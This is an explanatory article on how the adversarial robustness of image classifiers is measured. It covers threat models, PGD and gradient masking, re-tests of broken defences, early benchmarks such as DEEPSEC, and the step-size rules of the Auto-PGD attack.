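# Adversarial Robustness Leaderboards and Parameter-Free Attack Ensembles

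## What robust accuracy is and why attacks overestimate it

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is its answer. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which those answers stay correct when somebody deliberately makes small changes to the picture. Researchers measure it by attacking the classifier and counting the pictures it still classifies correctly. The count depends on the quality of the attack, and many published defences scored well because they were tested with weak or badly tuned attacks. In response, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues,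 2020) then introduced a public leaderboard of defences based on AutoAttack.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). The paper used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. It shows altered photographs that look unchanged to the eye, all of which AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labels "ostrich". Random changes rarely cause such errors. When random noise made handwritten digits barely readable to a person, the network still classified 51% correctly, but much fainter adversarial changes reduced this to zero.

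A claim of robustness is meaningful only under a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that without a threat model, a defence is either impossible to refute or trivially refuted. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker has access to the model's internals, including its gradients, which measure how the output changes with each pixel, while a black-box attacker has only the outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker fully knows the defence, following the cryptographic principle that nobody should rely on keeping a method secret.

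A threat model usually limits the size of the change an attacker may make to an image. The change, δ, is a list with one entry for every pixel value. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, and its ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The perturbation budget ε is the maximum allowed value of whichever norm the threat model uses. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, RobustBench sets ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 in ℓ2, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. The ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change all of these numbers at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 budget, spread evenly, allows only about 2.3 steps each, but the attacker may also use it all on one number and change that by half the full range. Scores under the two budgets measure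 robustness to different sets of changes, so they should not be ranked against each other.

The perturbation budget has to be small enough that the right answer stays the same. At ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞, an attacker can turn any picture uniform grey, so no classifier can beat guessing. Even with a sensible ε, this model of the attacker is narrow, since a real attacker may rotate the object or put a sticker on it. Carlini and colleagues defend it as a minimum test because a classifier that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, though passing does not guarantee that it will withstand those.

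### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right under every allowed change. For a classifier *f* and *n* test pictures *x*ᵢ with correct labels *y*ᵢ,

$$
\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{c} f_c(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right],
$$

where *p* is ∞ or 2 and *x*ᵢ + δ must remain a valid picture. The bracket is worth 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Because of the minimum, a single harmful δ anywhere in the allowed set costs the classifier that picture. No change at all (δ = 0) is also allowed, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

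The minimum is hard to compute. Even if every altered value had to land on a whole brightness step, one CIFAR-10 picture would have up to 17 to the power 3,072 permitted versions, a number of about 3,780 digits. Some methods avoid checking every version, but they can still face exponentially many cases. Most networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Because each ReLU has two states, a network with *n* of them can split the problem into as many as 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable as networks grow. Their solver discards many cases and could handle networks with 300 ReLUs. At that size a single input can still take a few hours, as Weng, Zhang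 and colleagues (2018) point out in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. They also showed that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee to come within a factor of roughly ln *n* of the smallest harmful change when changes are measured by the sum of their absolute entries.

So testers bound robust accuracy from above and below. An attack proposes one δ for each picture. If that δ works, the model is certainly not robust on that picture. If it fails, a better δ may still exist. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) makes the same point about distances, that a failed attack at radius ε does not prove the model safe at that radius. The share of pictures that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

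A certificate gives the lower bound on robust accuracy by proving, for a given picture, that no allowed change can alter the answer. For each ReLU whose input *z* can lie anywhere between *l* < 0 and *u* > 0, Weng and colleagues bound the output between two parallel lines, *uz*/(*u* − *l*) and *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). Carrying these lines through the layers gives a guaranteed range for every class score, and the picture is safe if the correct class stays ahead throughout these ranges. But the slack between the lines adds up from layer to layer, so many safe pictures go unproven.

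The lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy are sometimes close. Croce and Hein report a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified robust accuracy of 93.32%, which their attacks reduced to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies within a range of 0.64 points. That model was trained to be certifiable. For models trained without that aim, certified accuracy is often far below true robust accuracy, so RobustBench reports only upper bounds.

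Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Ordinary test accuracy can be too high or too low by chance, and testing on more images reduces the error. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, stress that accuracy under attack errs in only one direction, and only a better attack reduces that error. They call the gap between true and measured risk "obscurity", and it can be very large. The PixelDefend defence kept 75% accuracy under its original test but less than 10% under theirs. A defence can therefore rise in a ranking either by removing adversarial examples or by making them hard to find, and the score does not show which.

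### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Right and wrong are all-or-nothing and offer no slope to follow, so the attack works on a smooth stand-in, a loss *L* that grows as the classifier does worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. For an ℓ∞ budget each step is

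$$
x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\!\left(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L\big(f(x^{(k)}),y\big)\right).
$$

The attack starts at the original picture or at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the network's weights fixed, and moves every pixel value by the step size α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the allowed set back to its edge. For example, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, four upward steps bring a pixel value of 100 to 108. A fifth would make it 110, so the projection returns it to 108. The attack repeats this for a set number of iterations and succeeds if the network's answer becomes wrong. For ℓ2, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens δ when its ℓ2 norm exceeds ε.

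The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε from the original picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* as a quick way to make adversarial examples, but it is a poor test of robustness. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) mention an earlier paper that relied on FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a budget large enough to turn every picture the same grey.

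Mądry and colleagues' results show how much measured accuracy depends on the tester's effort. The same CIFAR-10 model scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. On handwritten digits, they also varied the number of restarts, or random starting points tried per picture. With one start, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps and 91.8% after 100. With twenty starts, it was 90.4% and 89.3%. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the iterations until the attack stops finding new errors, and cite a case that took a million iterations.

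More iterations do not fix a badly chosen step size α. If α is too small, the attack never reaches the edge of the budget, and if it is too large, the attack keeps overshooting the best points. Croce and Hein found that the loss soon levels off with a fixed step size, so the iteration count alone is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Their variant, Auto-PGD, sets the step size automatically.

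An attack can also overestimate robust accuracy because of the loss it maximises. Suppose a three-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 at one point and the other two 0.30 each. Its answer is right, and the cross-entropy is 0.92. At another point, it gives the correct class 0.45 and the others 0.54 and 0.01, so its answer is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the first point and miss the error. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) constructs a small network in which the point of highest loss is classified correctly. Many testers therefore use a margin loss, the highest wrong score minus the correct score, which is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. In one extreme case in Croce and Hein's tests, a CIFAR-10 model kept 79.67% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy, but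 41.16% when it used a different loss and targeted the wrong classes one at a time.

### Adversarial training, gradient masking and adaptive attacks

PGD is also the core of the most durable defence. Adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues tried with their one-step attack, feeds the network adversarial examples made against its current state. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimisations,

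$$
\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big],
$$

in which the attacker picks the worst δ and the trainer then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss there. On CIFAR-10 they ran 7 PGD steps of size 2/255 for every batch of pictures, with ε = 8/255. The result costs ordinary accuracy: 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same design trained normally.

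Other defences only disable the attack. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. A tiny change in a pixel then usually changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, although larger changes within the budget may still cause errors. *Gradient masking* means that a model lacks useful gradients but still has adversarial examples. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which also describes how to get around it by training a substitute model to imitate the defended one, attacking the substitute, and using the resulting adversarial examples on the defended model.

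Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five signs of gradient masking. These include a one-step attack beating an iterative one, a black-box attack beating a white-box one, and random sampling finding errors that gradients missed. None of these should happen if the gradient attack works properly, because the stronger attacker can always do what the weaker one does. The absence of all five signs does not prove that there is no masking, although researchers began to treat it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the signs do not cover every case, particularly among defences that inject random noise.

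A more thorough test uses an adaptive attack, which an attacker designs for a particular defence after working out why existing attacks would fail on it. The attacker can compute gradients for the rounding classifier as though the rounding step were absent, or average gradients over many runs of a randomised model to recover a usable direction. Carlini and colleagues regard adaptive attacks as the most important part of any evaluation and think tests without them are of very limited use. These attacks take skill and time, though, and their scores are hard to compare because two experts may attack two defences with unequal success. A fixed set of attacks tests every model in the same way but isn't adapted to any of them.

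### Scoring several attacks at once

A tester who runs more than one attack has to decide how to combine the results. The example below uses ten pictures and two attacks that succeed on mostly different pictures. The classifier gets the first picture wrong even without an attack (✓ marks a correct answer).

| Picture | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
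| No attack | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 90% |
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 50% |
| Attack B | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Worst case per picture | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 30% |

The average accuracy over the attacks is 55%. This describes an attacker who chooses an attack at random for each picture and accepts the result. Carlini (2019) observes that no attacker would do this in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, a comment on an early benchmark that averaged in this way. The average is also easy to inflate. Adding a third attack that never works, with a score of 90%, raises it to about 67%, although the classifier is exactly as fragile as before. The worst case per picture stays at 30%, since another attack cannot raise it.

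Reporting accuracy under the strongest single attack, 50% here, is better but still overestimates robust accuracy, because it assumes the attacker must use one method for every picture. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows how large the overestimate can be. If each of *n* attacks breaks a different one of *n* pictures, the error rate under the strongest attack is 1/*n*, while the true error rate is 100%. The definition of robust accuracy takes the minimum separately for each picture, and the score should do the same. Even the 30% is an upper bound, because an untried attack might break picture 8.

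In practice, the gap between the strongest attack and the worst case is usually modest. For one CIFAR-10 model, accuracy under Croce and Hein's four attacks was 56.64%, 35.93%, 35.41% and 61.30%, and the worst case, which counts a picture only if the model classifies it correctly under all four, was 34.22%. Reporting only the strongest attack would have overstated robustness by 1.19 points, and reporting the average, 47.32%, would have overstated it by about 13.

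Per-picture scoring assumes that the attacker can try several attacks and keep the best. Goodfellow notes that a white-box attacker can try them on a private copy of the model, but an attacker who first sees the picture at the last moment may lack the time. If the model is randomised, a change that fooled it once may not fool it on the next run, so the tester has to average each attack's success over repeated runs before choosing the best one for each picture.

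## 2017 to 2019: broken defences and the first shared scoreboards

Researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it themselves. They chose the attacks, set the step sizes and reported the model's accuracy under attack, and when an attack failed they had little incentive to look for a better one. In 2017 and 2018 other researchers looked for better attacks and found that most of the claims they examined were wrong.

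### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten methods from seven papers that try to recognise adversarial examples and reject them, instead of classifying them correctly. Six did much worse than their designers believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present, because the original tests had used weak attacks. One detector, which uses the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, caught 99% of the adversarial examples made by simple attacks such as FGSM. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

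An attacker who knew how the detector worked could evade any of the ten detectors. In several cases, Carlini and Wagner showed this by treating the detector's alarm as an extra class. Suppose the classifier gives ten classes the scores *Z*₁ to *Z*₁₀, and the detector returns a number *D* that is positive when it suspects an attack. They gave an eleventh class the score (*D* + 1) × max *Z*, which beats the other ten only when *D* is positive. An attack that gives the highest score to a wrong class among the original ten therefore fools both the classifier and the detector.

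The same trick failed at first against a detector based on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The detector runs the network repeatedly and flags an input if the answers vary. It still caught 60% of the new adversarial examples, so this first adaptive attack alone would have made the defence appear to work. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to a badly scaled loss. They replaced it with the sum of the losses of several copies of the network, each with its random choices fixed, and then succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times larger than for an undefended model but remained invisible.

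Some detectors relied on quirks of a particular dataset. One looked for patterns that ordinary pictures almost never contain. It worked on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, because the border pixels of MNIST pictures are nearly always exactly zero and the attacks had changed them. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between ordinary and attacked pictures. Checking such claims took a lot of work because the designers of seven of the ten methods did not release their code, even when asked.

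### Obfuscated gradients, BPDA and EoT

Nine of the defences accepted for the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Athalye and colleagues examined these nine and found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, a kind of gradient masking caused by a defence's design. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, under the threat model each paper stated.

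"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradients. *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. *Stochastic gradients* change from run to run because the defence makes random choices. *Vanishing or exploding gradients* occur when a defence repeats many computations on the image, which shrinks the gradient to almost nothing or makes it too large to use.

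| Defence | Method | Obfuscated gradient | Data | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | replaces each pixel value by a row of zeros and ones | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | compresses, crops or rebuilds the picture | shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags pictures by their distance from neighbouring ones | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
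| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random units of the network | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | rescales the picture and adds a border at random | stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the picture towards a more typical one | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the picture by the nearest one a generator can make | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |

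The figures are for each defence alone, without adversarial training, and the budgets differ, so the table does not rank the seven.

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Let *g* be a processing step with no useful gradient and *f* the classifier behind it. The attacker computes the output *f*(*g*(*x*)) exactly. Only when working backwards to find the gradient does the attacker replace *g* by a smooth stand-in. Many defences barely alter the picture, so that *g*(*x*) ≈ *x*, and then the stand-in can be the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

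$$
\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.
$$

Suppose *g* rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16, so that 100 becomes 96 and the true gradient is zero. With BPDA, the attacker computes the gradient at 96 and moves the original value of 100 in that direction. If the direction is upwards, the classifier's input stays the same until the value passes 104 and rounds to 112. The input then changes by 16, even though the attacker's budget is only 8. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. The stand-in for *g* must be used only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues also used it in the forward pass, the attack became much weaker or failed altogether because it was targeting a different model.

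Thermometer encoding shows how far a designer's own adaptive attack can fall short. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Its designers built a special attack for these codes, which left 50% accuracy at ε = 0.031, while BPDA left 0%. When they also used their attack for adversarial training, they reported 80% accuracy, which BPDA cut to 30%. Plain adversarial training keeps 47% under the same budget, so the encoding had made the model less robust. The original paper already included a warning sign, because adversarial examples transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left 80%. BPDA remains useful, and RobustBench lists a model from June 2024 whose accuracy it lowered from 72.08% to 68.94%.

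Random defences call for expectation over transformation, or EoT, which Athalye and others had introduced in 2017. If the defence applies a random transformation *t* before classifying, the attacker follows the gradient of the average output. That equals the average of the gradients, which *k* random draws can estimate:

$$
\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x)).
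$$

EoT needed only ten random draws per step to defeat stochastic activation pruning. Random resizing had kept 32.8% accuracy when its designers attacked it using a small set of fixed sizes and positions. They had dismissed an attack on the full range as computationally impossible. EoT reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries.

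When a defence contains a loop, the attacker can search over a different variable. If every picture of the form *h*(*z*) passes through the loop unchanged, the attacker can look for a *z* whose picture fools the classifier, without differentiating the loop. This should in principle defeat Defense-GAN, whose generator can itself produce adversarial examples, but the defence finds the nearest generated picture only approximately, and this error makes the attack fail. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time, so Defense-GAN is the defence they broke only partly.

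The two ICLR papers whose claims held up both used forms of adversarial training. One presented Mądry and colleagues' original method. The other's defence kept only about 15% accuracy at half the usual budget, but the paper had reported a similar figure because its evaluation used a strong attack.

### Logit pairing and the step size

A defence can make PGD fail without using rounding, randomness or loops. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar logits (raw class scores) to a picture and its adversarial version. They reported that this raised accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also proposed two methods that need less computation and no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing makes the logits of different ordinary pictures similar, and logit squeezing keeps all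 logits small.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) re-tested these methods with PGD, changing only the attack's settings. The table gives their results for 1,000 handwritten digits, with a budget of 76.5 brightness steps out of 255 (ε = 0.3).

| Model | 40 iterations of size 2.55, one start | 200 iterations of size 50, one start | 200 iterations of size 50, 10,000 starts |
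|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column uses the default attack settings of the time, under which logit squeezing seemed about 25 points worse than adversarial training but needed much less computation. Under the strongest attack, the gap was 83 points. When Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around a picture, they found many small peaks on the models trained with logit pairing or squeezing. An attack with small steps climbs the nearest peak and stays there, and on some pictures only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an error. Testing a picture that withstands every attempt takes two million gradient steps. Giving every model the same attack therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the same settings can be nearly adequate for one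 model and far too weak for another.

Adversarial logit pairing held up better, though the gain was small and uneven. On the digits, it added 1.7 points to a model trained on equal parts clean and adversarial images but took 2.3 points away from one trained only on adversarial images. The model that Kannan and colleagues released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Engstrom and colleagues had already reduced a related model, trained on the full ImageNet, to 0.6%.

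### The 2019 guidelines

In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues collected the lessons of these failures in guidelines. The nine authors included Athalye, who had broken many defences; Mądry, whose defence had survived; and Goodfellow and Kurakin, two of the three researchers who had proposed logit pairing.

Their main demand is that designers who have finished a defence change roles and try as hard as they can to break it. Much of the remaining advice consists of ways to catch a faulty attack:

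- Plot accuracy against the perturbation budget. A larger budget must never help the defender, and with no limit at all accuracy must fall to zero, because the attacker could replace the picture with one of another class.
- Check for gradient masking with an attack that uses no gradients and one that transfers adversarial examples from a similar model.
- For a randomised defence, fix the random choices first. An attack that cannot break even this version is probably not working.
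- Try any new attack on a defence that is already known to be broken.

They also ask authors to quote older defences at the lowest accuracy anyone has found. If a defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack cut that to 80%, the correct figure is 80%. They ask for code and trained models too, partly because rebuilding the defences in the ICLR study took five times as long as attacking them.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation, and they expect that some useless defences would pass every item. They included each item because it would have exposed several past mistakes, but a new kind of defence can cause a new mistake. A checklist also cannot supply the adaptive attack itself. All nine ICLR papers had argued that their defences withstood adaptive attacks. The designers of thermometer encoding had even built a special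 attack, but it was too weak. Someone who tries one reasonable loss function and honestly reports that it failed may have followed the advice and still overestimate robustness by tens of points. Croce and colleagues note that in 2020, even after the guidelines were published, Tramèr and others broke many defences whose designers had tried adaptive attacks.

Carlini and colleagues concluded that outsiders should re-test defences even if every author follows the guidelines. But they counted only one paper that re-evaluated existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Shared tests offered a way to do more of this re-testing.

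### Open challenges and competitions

In *MNIST challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited others to attack their defence. They trained a digit classifier adversarially at ε = 0.3 and published its design and training code, but kept its weights secret. Participants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 test images, and the organisers reported how many the hidden model classified correctly. The organisers also published a digital fingerprint of the weights at the start, so anyone could later check that they had not swapped the model.

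The best of these black-box attacks left 92.76% accuracy. In October 2017 the organisers released the weights, and the following month they opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks. A single run of PGD with 100 steps left 92.52%, and fifty random starts reduced this to 89.62%. Over almost four years, new attacks lowered accuracy only to 88.00%, a difference of 162 pictures out of 10,000. Short of a proof, it is hard to think of better evidence that a model's true robust accuracy is not far below its measured one. *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) applied the same format to small colour pictures, and its organisers released the weights that December.

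The two challenges, however, each ranked attacks on a single model, so they could not show whether another defence was better. The organisers hoped that researchers proposing new defences would set up similar challenges, but a fair comparison would then have required attackers to spend equal effort on each. Croce and colleagues also worry that, because researchers kept trying new attacks on the same few models, some of those attacks may be tuned to these models and work less well on others.

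The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) hosted competitions in 2017 and 2018 that accepted both attacks and defences. In 2017 the organisers ran the submitted attacks against the submitted defences, so a defence's result depended on which attacks had been entered. In AIcrowd's *Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* (2018), attackers looked for the smallest change that would fool a classifier, and defenders tried to make that change as large as possible. The average size of these changes does not translate directly into robust accuracy. If one model is fooled on two pictures by changes of size 0.1 and 1.9, and another is fooled on both by changes of size 1.0, their averages are the same, but with a budget of 0.5 the first model keeps 50% accuracy and the second keeps 100%. Both competitions also had a deadline, so a better attack discovered a month later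 could not change the results.

The RobustML website had no deadline and listed the robustness claims of published defences beside any evaluations that outsiders submitted, so readers could see whether somebody had already broken a defence. Nobody ran a standard attack on new entries, and Croce and colleagues report that outsiders submitted evaluations too rarely. A claim with no successful attack beside it might therefore be sound or just untested. RobustBench later addressed this gap by running the same baseline attacks on every entry.

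### DEEPSEC and robustness curves

Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *DEEPSEC*, set out to bring attacks and defences together in one body of code. According to the project's page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, they implemented 16 attacks and 13 defences, along with measures of how much a defence impairs ordinary use. The aim was sensible, since each re-test so far had begun with months of rebuilding other people's methods, which a common platform would have spared later researchers. The team also asked users to report bugs and send in better implementations.

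Carlini called these goals laudable and the results fundamentally flawed. Averaging over attacks was one of several problems he raised. The most serious was that DEEPSEC generated adversarial examples for an undefended model and then tested each defended model on the same images. DEEPSEC described this as a white-box test, but the attack never used the defended model's gradients. The scores therefore measured how well adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, and a defence can do well on that measure while having no robustness.

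He also found errors in the code. DEEPSEC's FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of handwritten digits, while his version reached 66% on the same model. DEEPSEC's version of the adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues used a smaller network, mixed in unaltered pictures and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. This may explain why the DEEPSEC paper ranked a weaker form of adversarial training above theirs. In one table, attacks on a digit classifier succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which cannot happen if the attack works, because every change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger.

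The way of counting could even reverse a comparison between two attacks. DEEPSEC tested a defence only on pictures that had already fooled the undefended model. A one-step attack produced 134 such pictures from 1,000 attempts, and 39% of them, or about 52, also fooled an adversarially trained model. The repeated version of the attack, which was stronger, produced all 1,000, and 163 of them fooled the same model, so its success rate was lower, at 16.3%, even though it found about three times as many errors.

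The design objection is more serious than the bugs. Carlini examined four of the 16 attacks and one of the 13 defences, and found a significant flaw in each. These flaws cast doubt on the other implementations without proving them wrong, and such bugs can be fixed. But replaying attacks from an undefended model was a design choice, and fixing the code would not have made the evaluation a white-box test. Carlini accepted that the tables could still serve as a study of how adversarial examples transfer.

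In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) replaced the single score with two curves, one plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget and the other against attack strength. They found that the ranking of two models can change with the attack's settings. For example, a model that leads at 4/255 may trail at 8/255, which a leaderboard with one fixed budget would not show. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), a later benchmark from the same line of work, kept the curves.

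A curve is still only as reliable as the attacks used to produce it. Croce and colleagues point out that Dong and colleagues tested only three ℓ∞ defences and two ℓ2 defences on CIFAR-10, and omitted some of the strongest defences and attacks then available. For a few models, Dong and colleagues measured higher accuracy than the original papers had reported, so their benchmark was less demanding than the defence designers' own tests.

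Dong and colleagues found that randomised defences are more robust to black-box attacks that query the model repeatedly. The supplement to the conference version, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020), describes how two of these attacks estimate a gradient. They move the picture by σ = 0.001 forwards and backwards in a random direction, subtract one result from the other, divide by 2σ and average over 100 directions. Dividing by 2σ multiplies the difference by 500, including any noise from the model's own random choices. Carlini and colleagues had already named randomised models as the most common type on which gradient-free attacks fail, so the defences' apparent advantage may come from the attacks' weakness.

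## Early 2020: an attack that sets its own step size and a loss that ignores scale

The 2019 guidelines called for testers to tune their attacks, but no guideline could specify the right settings for a defence that nobody had attacked before. In March 2020, Croce and Hein removed two of the choices that PGD depends on. Their attack, Auto-PGD (APGD), sets its own step size. Their loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), stays the same when all of a model's class scores are multiplied by the same positive number.

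They criticized PGD's fixed step size for three reasons. It does not guarantee convergence, even on problems far simpler than attacking a network. It ignores how many iterations the tester can run. PGD also continues in the same way whether or not the loss is still rising. Step sizes chosen by hand still cause trouble. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers for tabular data, followed up an odd result in which PGD had been weaker than the one-step FGSM. The conventional step size of 0.01 was the weakest setting tested, and PGD overtook FGSM only at steps of 0.05 or more.

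### How APGD works

Let *x*⁽ᵏ⁾ be the picture after *k* updates and η⁽ᵏ⁾ the current step size. For an ℓ∞ budget, each update has two parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z^{(k+1)}&=\Pi\big(x^{(k)}+\eta^{(k)}\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(x^{(k)})\big),\\
x^{(k+1)}&=\Pi\big(x^{(k)}+0.75\,(z^{(k+1)}-x^{(k)})+0.25\,(x^{(k)}-x^{(k-1)})\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second moves three quarters of the way to the point that step reaches and adds a quarter of the previous movement, a technique called momentum. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack uses the rescaled gradient instead of its sign, as PGD does. The first update has no previous movement to add, so it is an ordinary PGD step.

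APGD's initial step size is 2ε, the full width of the range in which a pixel value may move. Suppose ε is 8 and the original value is 100. The value can then range from 92 to 108, and the first step size is 16. The first update moves the value to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, PGD would move the value to 92. APGD takes three quarters of that move, −12, and adds a quarter of the previous move, +2, so the value becomes 108 − 12 + 2 = 98.

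APGD reviews the step size at checkpoints, which are fixed fractions of the total number of iterations *N*:

$$
p_0=0,\quad p_1=0.22,\quad p_{j+1}=p_j+\max(p_j-p_{j-1}-0.03,\;0.06),\quad w_j=\lceil p_jN\rceil .
$$

For 100 iterations the checkpoints fall at 0, 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The first interval lasts 22 iterations, and the later ones shrink by 3 at a time until they reach the minimum of 6. At each checkpoint after the first, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

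1. Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint raised the loss. (The paper calls this threshold ρ and sets it to 0.75.)
2. The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

Whenever it halves the step, it also goes back to the picture with the highest loss so far and continues from there.

Suppose that 14 of the first 22 updates raised the loss. This is below the threshold of 0.75 × 22 = 16.5, so the first condition holds and the step size drops from 16 to 8. Suppose also that the loss peaked at 1.9 after iteration 17 and has since fallen to 1.6. APGD returns to the picture from iteration 17 and searches around it with the smaller step. The next interval has 19 updates and a threshold of 14.25. If 16 of them raise the loss and the best value rises to 2.3, neither condition holds, and the step size stays at 8 at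 least until the next checkpoint, at iteration 57. If APGD halved the step at every checkpoint up to iteration 93, it would finish with a step size of 0.125.

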